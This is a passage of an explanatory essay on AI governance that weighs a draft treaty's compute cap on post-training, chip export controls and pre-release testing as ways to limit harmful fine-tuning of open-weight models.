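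The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on dangers from advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that would restrict fine-tuning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is any further training after the main run, including fine-tuning. This separate limit on post-training is for models that exist before the treaty takes effect. The team accepts that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but considers it feasible to prevent "large modifications to them via post-training".

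The limit would affect only large training runs. A 70-billion-weight model would have to train on about 240 billion tokens to use 10²³ FLOP, about 8,000 times as much text as the customer letters in the earlier example. A phone would need 2.8 million nights of LoRA training to do that much computation. The limit might stop a developer from adding major new abilities to an old model through a long reinforcement-learning run, but training an adapter that changes how the model responds to harmful requests would fall far below it.

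The drafters say they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do. Under the draft, the treaty's technical staff could also see the data used in monitored training runs, with restrictions to protect personal and commercial secrets. With that data, they could tell a harmful run from an ordinary one of the same size, which they couldn't do by counting operations. But they would see data only from monitored runs, so this would help against small modifications only if small runs were monitored too. Monitoring the training of small adapters would have to cover millions of phones and laptops.

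### Frontier training and open weights

Defenders can reply that these measures were never meant to catch small modifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to allow continued trade in quantities of chips "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". CNAS recommends on-chip mechanisms mainly for the data-centre chips that export controls already cover. The capability of the underlying model limits how dangerous a harmful adapter can be, and a short training run on a phone can't turn a weak model into a frontier one. Limits on frontier training could therefore reduce the number of very capable models available for anyone to modify.

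On this view, other tools should deal with modification. Developers can keep a model's weights private, or test deliberately modified versions of the model before publishing the weights. Lawmakers can require such tests and punish harmful uses. These measures also do not restrict ordinary fine-tuning.

The reply is convincing for closed models, because the developer keeps control of the weights, but critics have the better argument about open-weight models. Once weights are public, nobody can meaningfully control them, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and American free-speech protections for code make it legally difficult to restrict their publication. A single company therefore decides once whether to release a model, using the tests available at the time. If someone finds a more effective way to modify the model a year later, the company can't recall the copies. Laws on use still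 apply, but the authorities have to identify the person responsible, often after the harm has happened.

The critics' argument supports stricter testing of models before release more than tighter chip controls. Any device that can run an open-weight model with a little memory to spare may be able to fine-tune it, so a chip rule that prevented fine-tuning would also have to prevent much ordinary use. Testing before release comes too late for weights that are already public, and the risk from those models depends mainly on what they can do once someone has removed their safeguards.
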